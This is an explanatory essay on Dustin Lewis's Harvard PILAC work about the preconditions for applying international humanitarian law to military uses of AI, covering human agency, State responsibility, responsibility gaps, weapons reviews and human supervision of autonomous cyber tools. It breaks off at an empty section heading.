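# Preconditions for respecting international law when AI is used in war: the work of Dustin Lewis at Harvard Law School PILAC

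## The publications and the law they start from

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, is the international law that States made to govern conduct in war. It limits, among other things, whom a party may attack and whom it may detain. Between 2020 and 2022 Dustin Lewis, Research Director of the Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC), published a series of works on what must be in place for international law to work when armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI). He sets out a set of preconditions, the first of which is that humans, not artificial agents, apply the law. He qualifies nearly every precondition with "arguably" or "if the premise is valid", and other lawyers may contest his reading of existing law.

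The argument is Lewis's own. PILAC is a research program that does no advocacy and takes no institutional position on contested legal questions, according to HLS PILAC's *About PILAC*. The Swiss foreign ministry provided the program's seed funding.

### From "war algorithms" to preconditions

The work goes back to August 2016, when Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh (2016) published the PILAC report *War-Algorithm Accountability*. They tried to recast a debate that then centred on autonomous weapons by proposing the concept of a "war algorithm", meaning any algorithm that is written in computer code, is carried out by a built system, and could operate in connection with an armed conflict. The definition does not mention weapons, so it covers a program that ranks detainees by risk as well as a missile's guidance software. Lewis kept that breadth in all his later work on the subject.

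In September 2018, the Ethics + Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative granted PILAC $280,000 for a larger project. The funder thought public discussion focused too much on robots and other physical systems used in attacks. By November 2019, PILAC was running a project on the legal and policy dimensions of war algorithms, and Lewis drew on it in his work over the next two years.

Lewis avoids the dispute over what counts as AI by assuming a broad definition. An "AI-related tool or technique" can be a target-recognition system or something like the scheduling program the United States used to organise transport in the Gulf War of 1990–91. He calls a particular use of such a tool an "employment".

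The earliest of the works, *AI and Machine Learning Symposium* (Lewis, 2020), appeared on the international-law blog Opinio Juris in April 2020. In it, Lewis named four uses of AI in war that he said governments and scholars were neglecting: detention, humanitarian relief, uninhabited naval vessels and legal advice.

Detention shows why the choice of area matters. Some domestic courts use statistical risk scores in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, and an army might borrow the method to decide whom to hold. But in an international armed conflict, IHL lets a State intern a protected person (such as an enemy civilian) only if its security makes internment "absolutely necessary", and an occupying power needs "imperative reasons of security". Those are judgments about necessity, and it is hard to convert a probability score into one. The rules for conflicts with non-State groups are even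 less clear, so armies in those conflicts would have more room to copy the domestic systems, along with their known problems of poor data and poor proxies for legal criteria.

At sea, uninhabited vessels are hard to classify. A warship must, among other things, have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, and an uninhabited vessel does not easily meet those criteria. If an armed one counts as a torpedo, it must sink or become harmless after missing its target. If it counts as a naval mine, placing enough of them without the coastal State's consent could amount to an unlawful use of force. In humanitarian relief, Lewis sees that AI might help agencies find people in need faster and more fairly, but war makes representative data hard to collect. In legal advice, the concern is that military lawyers will end up validating decisions that a computational procedure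 has already reached. Several militaries have long used computational analysis for some of their targeting assessments.

Days after that piece came out, Lewis submitted a longer article to the *Moscow Journal of International Law*. In that article, *International Legal Regulation of the Employment of Artificial-Intelligence-Related Technologies in Armed Conflict*, Lewis (2020) asked what features any use of AI in war must have for anyone to be able to apply the rules of legal responsibility to it. In a December 2020 commentary, *Three Pathways to Secure Greater Respect for International Law concerning War Algorithms*, Lewis (2020) discussed what States and others can do in practice.

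Lewis introduced the word "preconditions" in *Preconditions for Applying International Law to Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* (2021), a chapter in a book from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. The chapter examined what must be in place before anyone can satisfactorily apply international law to software whose preset inputs partly or wholly exclude human interaction during an operation. Lewis wrote that the preconditions were largely generic and might suit other complex systems. The 2022 Cambridge Handbook chapter extended them to every AI-related tool or technique in armed conflict.

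### The stalled talks and the three pathways

Most of the diplomacy on these matters takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In 2016, after a few years of informal meetings, its member States set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Lewis recounts in the Moscow article that the group agreed on some principles, namely that IHL applies in full to all weapons systems and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using them, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. The States could not agree on how to define lethal autonomous weapons systems.

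States also disagreed over whether existing law is enough. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the group negotiate a binding instrument to secure "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of such weapons, which are selecting targets and deciding to engage them. The proposal reflected the view that it is illegitimate, and should be unlawful, for machines to control decisions on the use of force without sufficient human involvement. The United States and some others replied that IHL already suffices, and that greater precision might even spare civilians. By 2020 Lewis described the result as a normative impasse.

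*Three Pathways* is a response to that impasse. Lewis addresses it to States, international organizations, non-State parties to conflicts and others, and proposes that they do the following:

- form positions on the key legal issues and express them publicly;
- take measures on their own conduct;
- take steps on the conduct of others.

Lewis writes that none of these is sufficient by itself and that there are no doubt other pathways worth pursuing, but that each is arguably necessary to ensure that international law "is — or becomes — fit for purpose". That wording allows for two positions. States that think existing law is adequate can use their public positions to show how, while States that want a new rule can use theirs to show what is missing.

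Two features of the talks explain why Lewis thought this route necessary. A body that works by consensus can stall for as long as its members disagree, whereas a State can publish a legal position or change its own practice without waiting for the others. The talks also covered little besides weapons, so even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons would not have dealt with detention, relief or logistics. The weakness of this route is that States may have little motive to take it. Lewis lists secrecy and distrust between States among the conditions surrounding the talks, and both give a government reasons to keep its legal views general and its practice hidden.

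The disagreement is still open. On November 20, 2026, the treaty's review conference asked the experts to continue drafting a text until 2028 and to recommend what legal force it should have, but did not agree to open negotiations on a new protocol, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Midway through the conference, 98 States supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for one.

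### Primary rules, secondary rules and crimes

The IHL rules that arise most often in these debates concern attacks:

- **Distinction:** parties must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** a party may not launch an attack if the civilian harm it may expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates.
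- **Precautions:** parties must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

Lawyers call such rules primary, because they set out what a party must or must not do. Secondary rules determine what follows from a breach. For States, the secondary rules make up the law of State responsibility, which applies to every field of international law unless a treaty or a particular rule excludes it. Similar rules exist for international organizations such as NATO.

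A lawyer assesses State responsibility in four steps: attribution, breach, circumstances precluding wrongfulness, and consequences. Attribution means treating the conduct of particular people as the conduct of a State. Schmitt (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, which appears in the same volume as Lewis's cyber chapter, explains that the clearest case is the conduct of a State organ, such as the armed forces. A private group's conduct also counts if the group acts on the State's instructions or under its direction or control, but the conduct of "patriotic hackers" who act on their own initiative is generally not attributable to the State. Breach is the failure to do what a primary rule requires. The lawyer then asks whether any circumstance precludes wrongfulness, as the consent of the injured State can in some cases. If none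 does, the State must stop the act if it is continuing, offer assurances of non-repetition where the circumstances call for them, and make full reparation for the injury.

Individual criminal responsibility is separate from State responsibility, and the same attack can give rise to both. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try only natural persons, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its statute generally requires intent and knowledge as well as the prohibited conduct. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. An operator who neither meant nor foresaw what an AI system did might not meet this standard, even if the State that fielded the system has broken the law.

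### Turning a rule into requirements

In the Moscow article, Lewis takes a rule from this body of law, asks what someone would need to be able to do to apply it, and treats each answer as an attribute that the use of AI must arguably have.

Lewis derives six attributes from Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the rule of distinction. The civilian population, combatants, civilian objects and military objectives must each be discernible. It must be possible to distinguish the civilian population from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Lewis applies this list to machine learning that helps collect or evaluate intelligence, so it applies well before anyone fires a weapon. Ten more attributes come from the duty in Article 57 to cancel or suspend an attack. For example, it must be possible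 both to cancel and to suspend the attack, and someone must be able to evaluate whether the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected advantage. Lewis leaves open how far AI may itself help make these judgments, saying the question "warrants attention", and PILAC papers from 2025 and 2026 address it.

Lewis uses the term "reconstructability" for the possibility of piecing together, before, during and after a use of AI, what went into the computational components, how they functioned, what came out, and who adopted them. Reconstructability helps in attributing conduct, establishing a breach and determining the consequences. If two allied States jointly used software to rank targets over a series of attacks, an outsider seeking to hold either of them responsible would need to attribute the conduct to each State, detect the first unlawful attack, and tell whether the later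 ones continued the same wrong.

Lewis argues that a use of AI which lacks one of these attributes would preclude the application of responsibility, and may arguably be impermissible for that reason. The inference is more convincing for some attributes than for others. If an army fires a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, the firing is plainly the State's conduct and the failure to distinguish looks like an ordinary breach, so responsibility applies. Schmitt makes a related point about cyber operations, that autonomy can make attribution harder factually but not legally. A military unit's operation is attributable to its State whether or not the unit could have anticipated the results. Lewis's argument is strongest for reconstructability, because without a trail of evidence it may be impossible to establish that a breach took place.

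Lewis anticipates two objections to the method. Those who want new prohibitions may complain that it only examines existing obligations. Lewis replies that it is disputed whether their calls specify what a new obligation would entail, and that a detailed list of what the law already requires would help both sides see what is missing. The other objection is that international law addresses the responsibility of armed groups less fully than that of States. Lewis replies that the same list could apply to armed groups, with the necessary changes, under the principle that IHL binds all parties to a conflict equally. That principle settles which obligations the groups have, but it does little to supply the missing rules on what follows when they break them.

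### What "respecting" the law covers

In the 2022 chapter, Lewis defines respecting international law as applying it, observing it, and making it possible to establish responsibility when someone breaks it. This is broader than the everyday sense of obeying the law. The earlier cyber chapter defined a "satisfactory application" of the law in almost the same way, as one that accords with the binding rule's object and purpose, helps people observe the rule, and helps establish responsibility for a breach.

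The wider definition changes what an armed force has to show. A targeting system might strike only lawful targets for a year but keep no usable record of why it selected them. The force using it would have respected the law in the narrow sense, but would arguably fall short of Lewis's definition, because no one could have established a violation if one had occurred. Lewis allows that responsibility may be either an integral part of respect or a corollary of it. A reader who accepts only the narrow definition will have less reason to accept the preconditions that concern investigation and consequences after the event.

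The definition also separates Lewis's project from most writing on "responsible AI". Lewis observes that this phrase is not a term of art in international law, "at least not yet". A company or a defence ministry can define it however it likes. International law is the only binding framework that States have agreed on for conduct in armed conflict, and it already establishes what responsibility involves for States. Lewis therefore suggests that anyone who defines "responsible AI" for war should consider the preconditions.

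## Humans as the only agents who can apply the law

Lewis's first precondition concerns who applies the law. He writes that humans are arguably "the agents for the exercise and implementation of international law" that binds States and international organizations. An agent here is someone who can put a rule into effect for a State or use it to judge the conduct of others. For example, a commander puts a rule into effect by calling off an attack on learning that the target is a school, and a judge uses the rule to decide whether an attack that went ahead was lawful. Software might detect the school, but on Lewis's reading of existing law, it cannot be the agent that applies the rule protecting the school.

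Much of the framework depends on this claim, because the later preconditions assign their tasks to human agents. But Lewis has changed the claim's wording twice, in ways that affect how much a military could hand over to AI.

### Three versions of the precondition

Lewis first stated the precondition in his chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, edited by Liivoja and Väljataga (2021). He wrote that the exercise and implementation of the law may not rest "partly or fully" with artificial agents. In the 2022 chapter, he wrote that the "primary" exercise and implementation may not rest with them "partly or wholly". He also repeated the rule for outsiders who assess a State's conduct and for people who apply the ICC statute.

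The third version comes from *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, a PILAC paper of January 2025. Lewis and Sweeney (2025) argue that only humans are capable of "administering the performance" of a State's IHL obligations. They conclude that a State cannot perform an obligation by relying "solely" on an artificial agent, such as an AI system whose effects cannot also be ascribed to a human with authority to act for the State.

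Three uses of AI in an attack bring out the difference. The entries are inferences from each wording.

| Use of AI | 2021: not "partly or fully" | 2022: not the "primary" exercise | 2025: not "solely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software estimates the civilian harm; a commander weighs it and decides | Barred, if the estimate is part of applying the rule | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A commander activates a system that then selects and strikes targets alone | Barred, if selecting lawful targets is part of applying the rule | Arguably barred | Allowed, if the strikes count as the commander's conduct |
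| A system acts, and no authorised human's conduct accounts for what it does | Barred | Barred | Barred |

Read literally, the 2021 version would bar some of the ways armies already use computers in targeting assessments. If estimating civilian harm is part of applying the proportionality rule, a program that produces the estimate performs part of that application. Lewis may have added "primary" to the 2022 version to avoid this result, but he does not define the word. It could be a label for the application of the law he has just described, in which case the 2022 version bars as much as the 2021 one.

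The 2025 version gives machines the most room. It still reserves the administration of an obligation's performance to people, without exception, but no longer every step within it. A commander who switches on a weapon that finds its own targets could satisfy this premise. Lewis and Sweeney add a second premise, on the "cognitive agency" that the human must exercise, and only that premise could exclude cases like this one.

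### The argument from how States act

Lewis and Sweeney reach their conclusion in roughly five steps:

1. A State is a legal person, but it cannot act by itself. It acts through people.
2. When jurists laid the foundations of the present law, States had no material means of acting except through people.
3. A State therefore gives the authority to act for it, ultimately, only to natural persons. As far as the authors are aware, the international law of armed conflict has no recognised notion of legal capacity for artificial agents.
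4. Their research found no State that expressly claims otherwise.
5. The capacity to administer the performance of a State's obligations is thus arguably reserved to humans, and the State must ensure that humans with the necessary authority do so.

The opening step of the argument has good authority. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the 2001 articles on State responsibility, wrote in its commentary on article 2 that an act of the State must involve "some action or omission by a human ...". It cited *German Settlers in Poland*, a 1923 advisory opinion, which said that States can act only "by and through their agents and representatives". The 1923 phrase does not mention humans because nobody needed to specify them then. That fits the second step of the argument, but it also means that the phrase does not rule out non-human agents.

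The Commission was explaining whose conduct counts as the State's when someone alleges a wrong. Lewis and Sweeney extend the passage to the question of who can fulfil a State's obligations. Someone has to act to cancel an attack, but a State can obey the rule against attacking civilians without anyone acting, by attacking nobody. The claim that fulfilling an obligation requires a human agent is therefore more convincing for duties that call for a decision, such as weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage.

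### What States have said about machines

Lewis and Sweeney support the premise by citing a military manual, working papers, political declarations and statements from the weapons talks. They say, with justified caution, that these positions "appear to support the fundamental logic" of their approach.

Most of the positions concern accountability. In March 2024, Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway reaffirmed that individual responsibility for violations "can never be transferred to machines". The United Kingdom said in 2019 that legal accountability "will always devolve to a human being". Russia wrote in 2024 that responsibility rests with the official who assigns the system its mission and orders its use. A government can hold all these views and still let a machine alone distinguish soldiers from civilians, as long as an officer is held responsible for the result.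 Russia's statement comes close to describing this.

Some positions concern who is bound by the law. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* states that "it is persons who must comply with the law of war". In August 2024, ten States, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan, wrote that IHL imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not machines". These statements rule out a weapon owing a duty under IHL, but they leave open how the people and States who owe the duties may carry them out. People often carry out duties by automatic means. For example, a debtor who sets up a standing order has paid when the bank's computer sends the money.

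Two of the cited positions come closer to supporting the argument. One is Switzerland's 2016 statement that the Geneva Conventions and their 1977 Protocols were "undoubtedly conceived with States and individual humans as agents" for exercising and implementing the rights and obligations in them. Lewis's precondition follows this wording almost word for word. But the Swiss statement describes what the drafters had in mind and does not rule out States using another kind of agent.

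The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) went further in 2019, writing that combatants have "a unique obligation to make the judgements required of them" by the rules on hostilities, and that this responsibility cannot pass to a machine, a piece of software or an algorithm. This statement covers nearly all of the precondition as it applies to attacks, but the ICRC is not a State. The citations therefore show wide agreement that machines cannot be held responsible for violations, but give much less support to the claim that only humans can perform the obligations.

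### The responsibility gap

Lewis and Sweeney also argue that a "responsibility gap" may arise if a use of AI is not attributable to the State through some human acting on its behalf. IHL would then govern the conduct, but no State would be responsible for it. Brazil made a similar point in 2019, when it said that IHL applies to autonomous weapons only as long as there is someone to hold accountable.

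The phrase is also common in criminal law, with a different meaning. Jain, in the same volume as Lewis's cyber chapter, uses it for cases in which an algorithm, or a person relying on one, carries out an unlawful attack and no human has the guilty mind that the war crime requires. Jain accepts that some of these cases will be impossible to prosecute and proposes holding the warring party itself responsible. That solution works only if there is no second gap in State responsibility.

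There are good reasons to think there is none. Haataja, also writing in that volume, treats autonomous software as a tool. The people who program and deploy it exercise their control in advance, so autonomy changes the link between human and outcome but does not remove it.

Haataja gives the example of Mayhem, software that won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Mayhem found and patched flaws in its own software and exploited flaws in its rivals', and no human could intervene once it was running. Its choices about which flaws to patch often surprised its developers. If a State's armed forces used such a system unlawfully, the State would still be responsible, because an official with apparent authority used it. State responsibility does not require proof of intent unless the rule that the State broke does.

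Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, takes more seriously the possibility that human conduct might be absent. Like the 2025 PILAC paper, the article starts from the Commission's work and concludes that there can be no State responsibility without human conduct. Boutin adds that the conduct must have caused the breach or contributed to it. The conduct of an operator who formally supervises a system but has no real ability to influence it may not meet this requirement.

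Boutin looks further up the chain of command. When an air-defence system in automatic mode fires at the wrong object, the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy it and set the limits within which it could fire. With software that recommends targets faster than an operator can assess them, it may be the decision to adopt the software. Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap for States, since someone can always trace the wrong back to a human choice. The only doubtful case is a future AI so independent that its link to any human is too weak to count.

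If these accounts are right that a human decision lies behind every military system now in use, the State is responsible for what the system does, and the threat of a gap in responsibility gives little reason to accept Lewis and Sweeney's precondition. The 2025 version would also be very easy to satisfy, since a State would hardly ever be relying "solely" on a machine. Secrecy or missing records may still hide the decision from outsiders, which would make the State's responsibility harder to prove but would not remove it.

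### Silence in the law and legal personality

One objection to the precondition is that the old law does not mention artificial agents because nobody had imagined them, so its silence does not amount to a prohibition. Lewis and Sweeney partly concede this, acknowledging that the absence of contrary State practice "does not necessarily amount to an implied acceptance" of their premise. They reply that the status quo arguably holds until there is enough evidence that States are deliberately trying to change the law by a recognised method.

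The reply is reasonable if the status quo is that only humans have the capacity in question, but that is the point in dispute. A critic could equally say that States have never settled the matter, so there is no existing rule to change. IHL does cover new technology, but this does not settle whether a human must be the one to comply with it. As Boutin notes, the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the established principles of humanitarian law apply to all kinds of weapons, including "those of the future", so an attack guided by AI must comply with the law.

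A State might also try to create a new kind of agent by giving software legal personality, as most States already do for companies. A 2016 European Parliament report raised the possibility of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", and drew considerable criticism. According to Haataja, the Commission's articles use the terms "organ" and "entity" broadly enough to cover a software agent, and the agent's programming could count as the State's instructions. The State would remain responsible, so it could not use legal personality to escape liability.

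Boutin considers a similar route for the highly independent AI of the future. Under article 8 of the Commission's articles, a State might be responsible for an AI system as it is for a private group acting on its instructions. Boutin thinks this would solve the problem of attribution, but dislikes the implication that AI systems are independent agents and would rather preserve the role of humans. In giving a reason not to extend the law, Boutin assumes that States could extend it. If they could, the restriction to humans is part of the present law, and States could change it without contradicting the idea of a State.

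Lewis and Sweeney's claim is about the law as it stands, and they found no legal proceeding anywhere that gave AI legal agency or personhood. For example, in the public filings they examined from US lawsuits against insurers that used AI to help decide claims, the insurers did not rely on AI personhood as a defence. Lewis and Sweeney acknowledge that some non-humans have a special legal status, including corporations, rivers and a puma that an Argentine court recognised as a subject of rights, but they regard these as arguably exceptional. These examples support their claim more than they say, because none is a non-human agent that carries out a legal obligation by itself. A corporation acts through its staff, and a river or a puma can hold rights without having to perform any duties.

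### Whether machines might apply the law better

The other main objection is that the law once assumed human agents but should no longer do so. On this view, artificial agents might in time do some or all of the mental tasks that an obligation requires, and might do some of them better than people.

The fullest debate on this point concerns autonomous weapons. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, observed that nearly every critique of these weapons rests on the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human. Heller thinks such critics expect too much of human judgment. Soldiers suffer from cognitive biases, negative emotions and situational pressure, and machines free of these limits could identify targets more accurately. Gaps in accountability also exist already. A soldier who attacks a vehicle because they genuinely but mistakenly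 believe it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, so Heller considers a gap created by autonomous weapons a concern only if it is larger than the present one.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that people have these limits but rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons systems (AWS). Armed forces mostly combine people and machines, so errors come from both and compound each other. Programmers and the workers who label training data build their own assumptions into a system, for instance that a person who often changes phone numbers may be a combatant. There are also no good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with a machine's. Distinction and proportionality require judgments about context that go beyond recognising objects. Bo adds that the existing accountability gap is a reason to reform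 the law on war crimes and does not justify accepting another gap.

In the same symposium, Schwarz and Renic (2025) also replied to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, and Heller (2025) answered them and Bo in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

Heller's argument bears only indirectly on Lewis's precondition, because Heller compares results while Lewis makes a claim about legal capacity. Better results don't necessarily confer legal capacity; for example, a country may require its judges to be human even if a program would make fewer mistakes. Shereshevsky and Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, likewise argue against autonomous weapons without deciding whether the weapons could outperform humans, since they consider their argument relevant either way. But if Heller is right about accuracy, States would have a reason to change the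 rule that Lewis describes, and civilians near a target would have a reason to want that change.

Lewis and Sweeney reply that the objection conflates administering the performance of an obligation with executing the tasks within it. A program might be better than any officer at estimating how many people are in a building, but officers would still ensure that the State meets its obligation, using the program's estimate. Commanders already rely in this way on analysts who have no power to order a strike.

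The distinction is sound, since skill at a task does not give anyone authority to act for a State. A civilian engineer may predict blast damage better than the general staff and still cannot order an attack. But this shows only that better machines would not automatically acquire legal capacity. Lewis and Sweeney's claim that the capacity must stay with humans still depends on their premises about how States act, and those premises have weaknesses.

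The distinction also becomes harder to apply as machines take over more of the tasks. Bo cites a report by the Israeli magazine +972 on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as potential targets. One source in the report said that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. An officer who does this has made a decision, so the State is not relying "solely" on the machine. But the officer has done almost none of the mental work that the obligations of distinction and proportionality require, and it is doubtful that such a check amounts to administering the performance of either obligation.

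## The conditions for users, outside observers and the International Criminal Court

The 2022 chapter has three lists of preconditions, each beginning with the requirement that humans apply the law. The eight preconditions in one list concern the State or international organization that uses the AI-related tool and acts through its engineers, operators, commanders and legal advisers. The six in another concern people outside the operation, such as another State's lawyers or the judges of an international court. The five in the third concern the people who apply the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), including prosecutors, defence counsel and judges.

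Lewis does not sort the conditions by time, but most belong to a particular stage:

| Stage | State or organization using the tool | Outsiders | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Humans apply the law | Humans apply the law | Humans apply the law |
| Before use | Sufficiently understand the tool's performance and effects; work out which law applies; assess whether the planned use would be lawful | | |
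| Before and during use | Impose the limits that the law requires | | |
| After use, or once it comes to light | Assess whether the use was lawful; assess any suspected violation and the State's responsibility for it; help bring about the consequences | Discover the use; attribute it; work out which law applies; assess possible violations; help bring about the consequences | Discover a person's conduct; determine jurisdiction; judge criminal responsibility; help bring about punishment |

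Lewis argues that, if the premises behind the lists are valid, the absence of any one condition "may be preclusive" of something integral to respecting international law. Each condition is therefore arguably necessary, but meeting them all would not guarantee respect for the law. Lewis calls the analysis "far from comprehensive" and expects that particular conflicts or tools may reveal more conditions. An army that skipped the legal assessment but happened to strike only lawful targets might not break any rule on attacks, yet an element of respect would arguably be missing. The Moscow article added that such a use may be impermissible, but the 2022 chapter does not.

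The lists are also very broad. The same eight conditions apply to a program that schedules supply trucks and to one that selects targets, and Lewis does not say how much less effort should go into meeting them for the scheduling program.

The lists come almost unchanged from Lewis's 2021 chapter on autonomous cyber capabilities, which also has eight, six and five entries. In 2022 Lewis widened the subject from cyber tools to all AI, replaced "applying" the law with "respecting" it, and changed how he groups the people involved. The 2021 chapter has two categories of actor, those involved in a use and those who are not, and deals with the ICC separately. The 2022 version makes the people who apply international criminal law a third category. Lewis also wrote in 2021 that a State's conduct "arguably must be" open to discovery by outsiders, and he dropped "arguably" in 2022. He gives no argument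 for extending the lists to all AI beyond his earlier remark that they were largely generic.

### Before use: understanding and legal review

A hypothetical case shows what the conditions require. An army at war protects its supply network with software that strikes back at intruders. The software traces each intrusion to a server and permanently disables that server's storage drives without human approval. Enemy hackers break in from a rented server in their own country. The software strikes, and the damage spreads through a storage system that the server shares with a hospital, causing the hospital's network to fail. Nobody in the army knew of the connection. In this example, the strike counts as an attack under IHL, which is not certain for every cyber operation.

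Lewis requires users to understand how the tool performs and what effects it has in the specific circumstances. This includes understanding what the whole arrangement of people and machines depends on, and how those dependencies interact with the circumstances. The army's engineers understood their own software well but knew nothing about the server it would hit.

Lewis sets no threshold for "sufficient" understanding, so it is impossible to say whether theirs met it. Requiring them to foresee every connection between computers would rule out any tool that strikes at unfamiliar servers. If they needed to know only how the software picks a target, the army met the condition and the hospital still lost its network. A workable standard, which Lewis's text allows but does not state, would lie between the two. For instance, the army might need to know how far the damage can spread and what kinds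 of civilian system often share servers with intruders.

Tools that strike back make this problem worse. As Liivoja and Väljataga point out, armed forces generally build an offensive cyber tool for a single use, so lawyers can study its target and intended effects in some detail. A defensive tool that acts inside an adversary's network has to respond to any intruder, who could be an enemy soldier, a criminal or another State's spy. It may also have to work in both war and peace, which makes it harder to determine the applicable law in advance. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian army's research centre, finds the core legal issues "not novel" but also calls this kind of defence "particularly complicated", because the system would need to make difficult legal and factual assessments.

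Lewis also requires a legal assessment before use. Users may start only the uses that pass this assessment, and only under the conditions that made them pass. Lewis supports this with writings and State papers on weapons reviews, including his own 2019 list of 16 elements to consider when reviewing weapons that involve AI. The main treaty rule on such reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges the Protocol's 174 parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances".

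A weapons review is easier to pass than the assessment Lewis describes. Margulies, a law professor who writes on proportionality in the cyber volume, explains that a State need only find some use of the weapon that is consistent with IHL. The army's software would probably pass, since it could lawfully disable some enemy servers. Lewis's assessment concerns the use the army plans, in the circumstances it expects.

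Tattersall and Copeland, writing on weapons reviews in the same volume, would narrow the difference. When software carries out part of a decision to use force, they want reviewers to examine how it does so as well as what damage it can do. They would repeat the review if the software changes itself substantially, and they suggest programming specially protected objects into it as a "red line". This would help protect a hospital, for example, only if the software could recognise it.

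They also report that few States have publicly acknowledged reviewing cyber capabilities. Each State applies its own definition of a weapon, and the treaty does not require it to review tools outside that definition. Software for detention or logistics would usually not count as a weapon. Lewis's condition also covers those tools, but no treaty duty as clear as the one in Article 36 supports it there.

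In the invented case, a serious assessment would probably have led the army to narrow the tool's task. The software could block intruders on the army's own network without restriction, but outside it could strike only servers that staff had already examined. That would have protected the hospital but left some intruders free to try again.

### During use: limits on software that excludes people

The 2021 chapter is about software whose preset inputs partly or wholly exclude people from its operation. Yet Lewis says that humans need to impose legal limits before and during use, and arguably need to revise them if circumstances materially change. He does not explain how people can revise the limits while they are excluded from the software's operation.

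Limits set in advance solve part of the problem because they continue to restrain the software while it runs. A list of known hospital addresses, for example, would work at night with nobody on duty. But the hospital in the invented case was not on any list, so a new limit would be needed once someone discovered that damage was spreading to it.

Whether the army can meet the condition depends on what counts as one "employment". If an employment covers the months the software guards the network, the army can meet the condition by having staff revise the software's limits between strikes. If it covers a single two-second strike, circumstances will rarely change in that time, and no person could react if they did.

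The hardest case is software that runs for a long time while its operators cannot reach it. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Haataja explains that the plant's computers were not networked, so Stuxnet carried all its functions in its own code and worked without real-time human control. If Lewis is right, a State should release such a tool only when it has good reason to expect that nothing important will change, or should design the tool so that it can stop.

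The clearest legal basis for intervening during use is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Lewis cites this rule when he says that users may need to let people monitor, suspend or cancel some uses, but only "to the extent, if any, required" by the applicable law. The words "if any" leave open whether the law ever requires a human to be able to step in.

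Jensen, a former legal adviser to US commanders, argues for something close to that possibility. In a chapter on precautions in attack, Jensen finds no rule that requires human judgment in selecting and attacking targets. Some attacks, such as missile launches, cannot be called back, so the duty to cancel them ends at launch. Jensen still accepts that every autonomous weapon system must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence it receives from outside or gathers itself. On this view, the army's software could satisfy the rule by recognising hospital traffic and stopping without human help, though Lewis would still ask whether a human was applying the law.

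The phrase "becomes apparent" could also be read to let a commander escape the duty by not watching, since nothing would then become apparent. The separate duty to take constant care to spare civilians is a strong reason to reject that reading.

A person can watch an autonomous system for trouble without approving every strike. This addresses the objection that human supervision slows the system down. Liivoja and Väljataga observe that a person who second-guesses the system at every step would probably defeat the purpose of autonomy. But if the damage took an hour to reach the whole hospital and the first signs appeared within a minute, someone with a stop control could have prevented most of it without delaying the original strike. Lewis's condition is most useful in cases like this, where the first action is too fast for a person to stop but its effects spread slowly enough for someone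 to intervene.

### After use: finding fault with one's own State

Lewis says that after a strike, the army's own people need to establish who did what, under what conditions, and whether the tool performed as expected. If they suspect a violation, they have to assess whether their own State is responsible under the law of State responsibility and, if it is, arguably help bring about the consequences.

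In the review Margulies proposes, designers would test which changes to the inputs or software would have led to a different result, and then apply the lessons. Reviewers would be more independent of the chain of command than current IHL requires. Where feasible, the State would also supply a software patch to repair the harm to civilian or third-party networks. Margulies admits that this last proposal departs furthest from existing law and is the least practicable.

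Whether the hospital's loss was a breach depends on which rule applies. Schmitt notes that under IHL an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts can excuse a State. The rule on respecting other States' sovereignty is stricter because it does not require intent. If the hospital had been in a neutral country and its systems had permanently stopped working, the army's State would have violated that country's sovereignty on the prevailing view, even if nobody could have foreseen the damage. Schmitt thinks a mistake of fact should not excuse such a violation, since the victim would otherwise bear the loss.

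Schmitt concludes that autonomy "presents few challenges" to the law, but he limits this conclusion to sovereignty and the rule against coercive intervention in another State's affairs. Autonomy makes consequences less certain, which creates "dilemmas of fact, not law". Haataja reaches a similar conclusion about attribution, where the difficulties are the same as for cyber operations in general.

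These views weaken one part of Lewis's argument. A State can be responsible for a tool that its officers did not understand, so establishing responsibility does not always require their understanding, which matters more for avoiding violations. But if the main difficulties are factual, people need a way to find out the facts, and Lewis's conditions on investigation and assessment address this.

### Outsiders and the double black box

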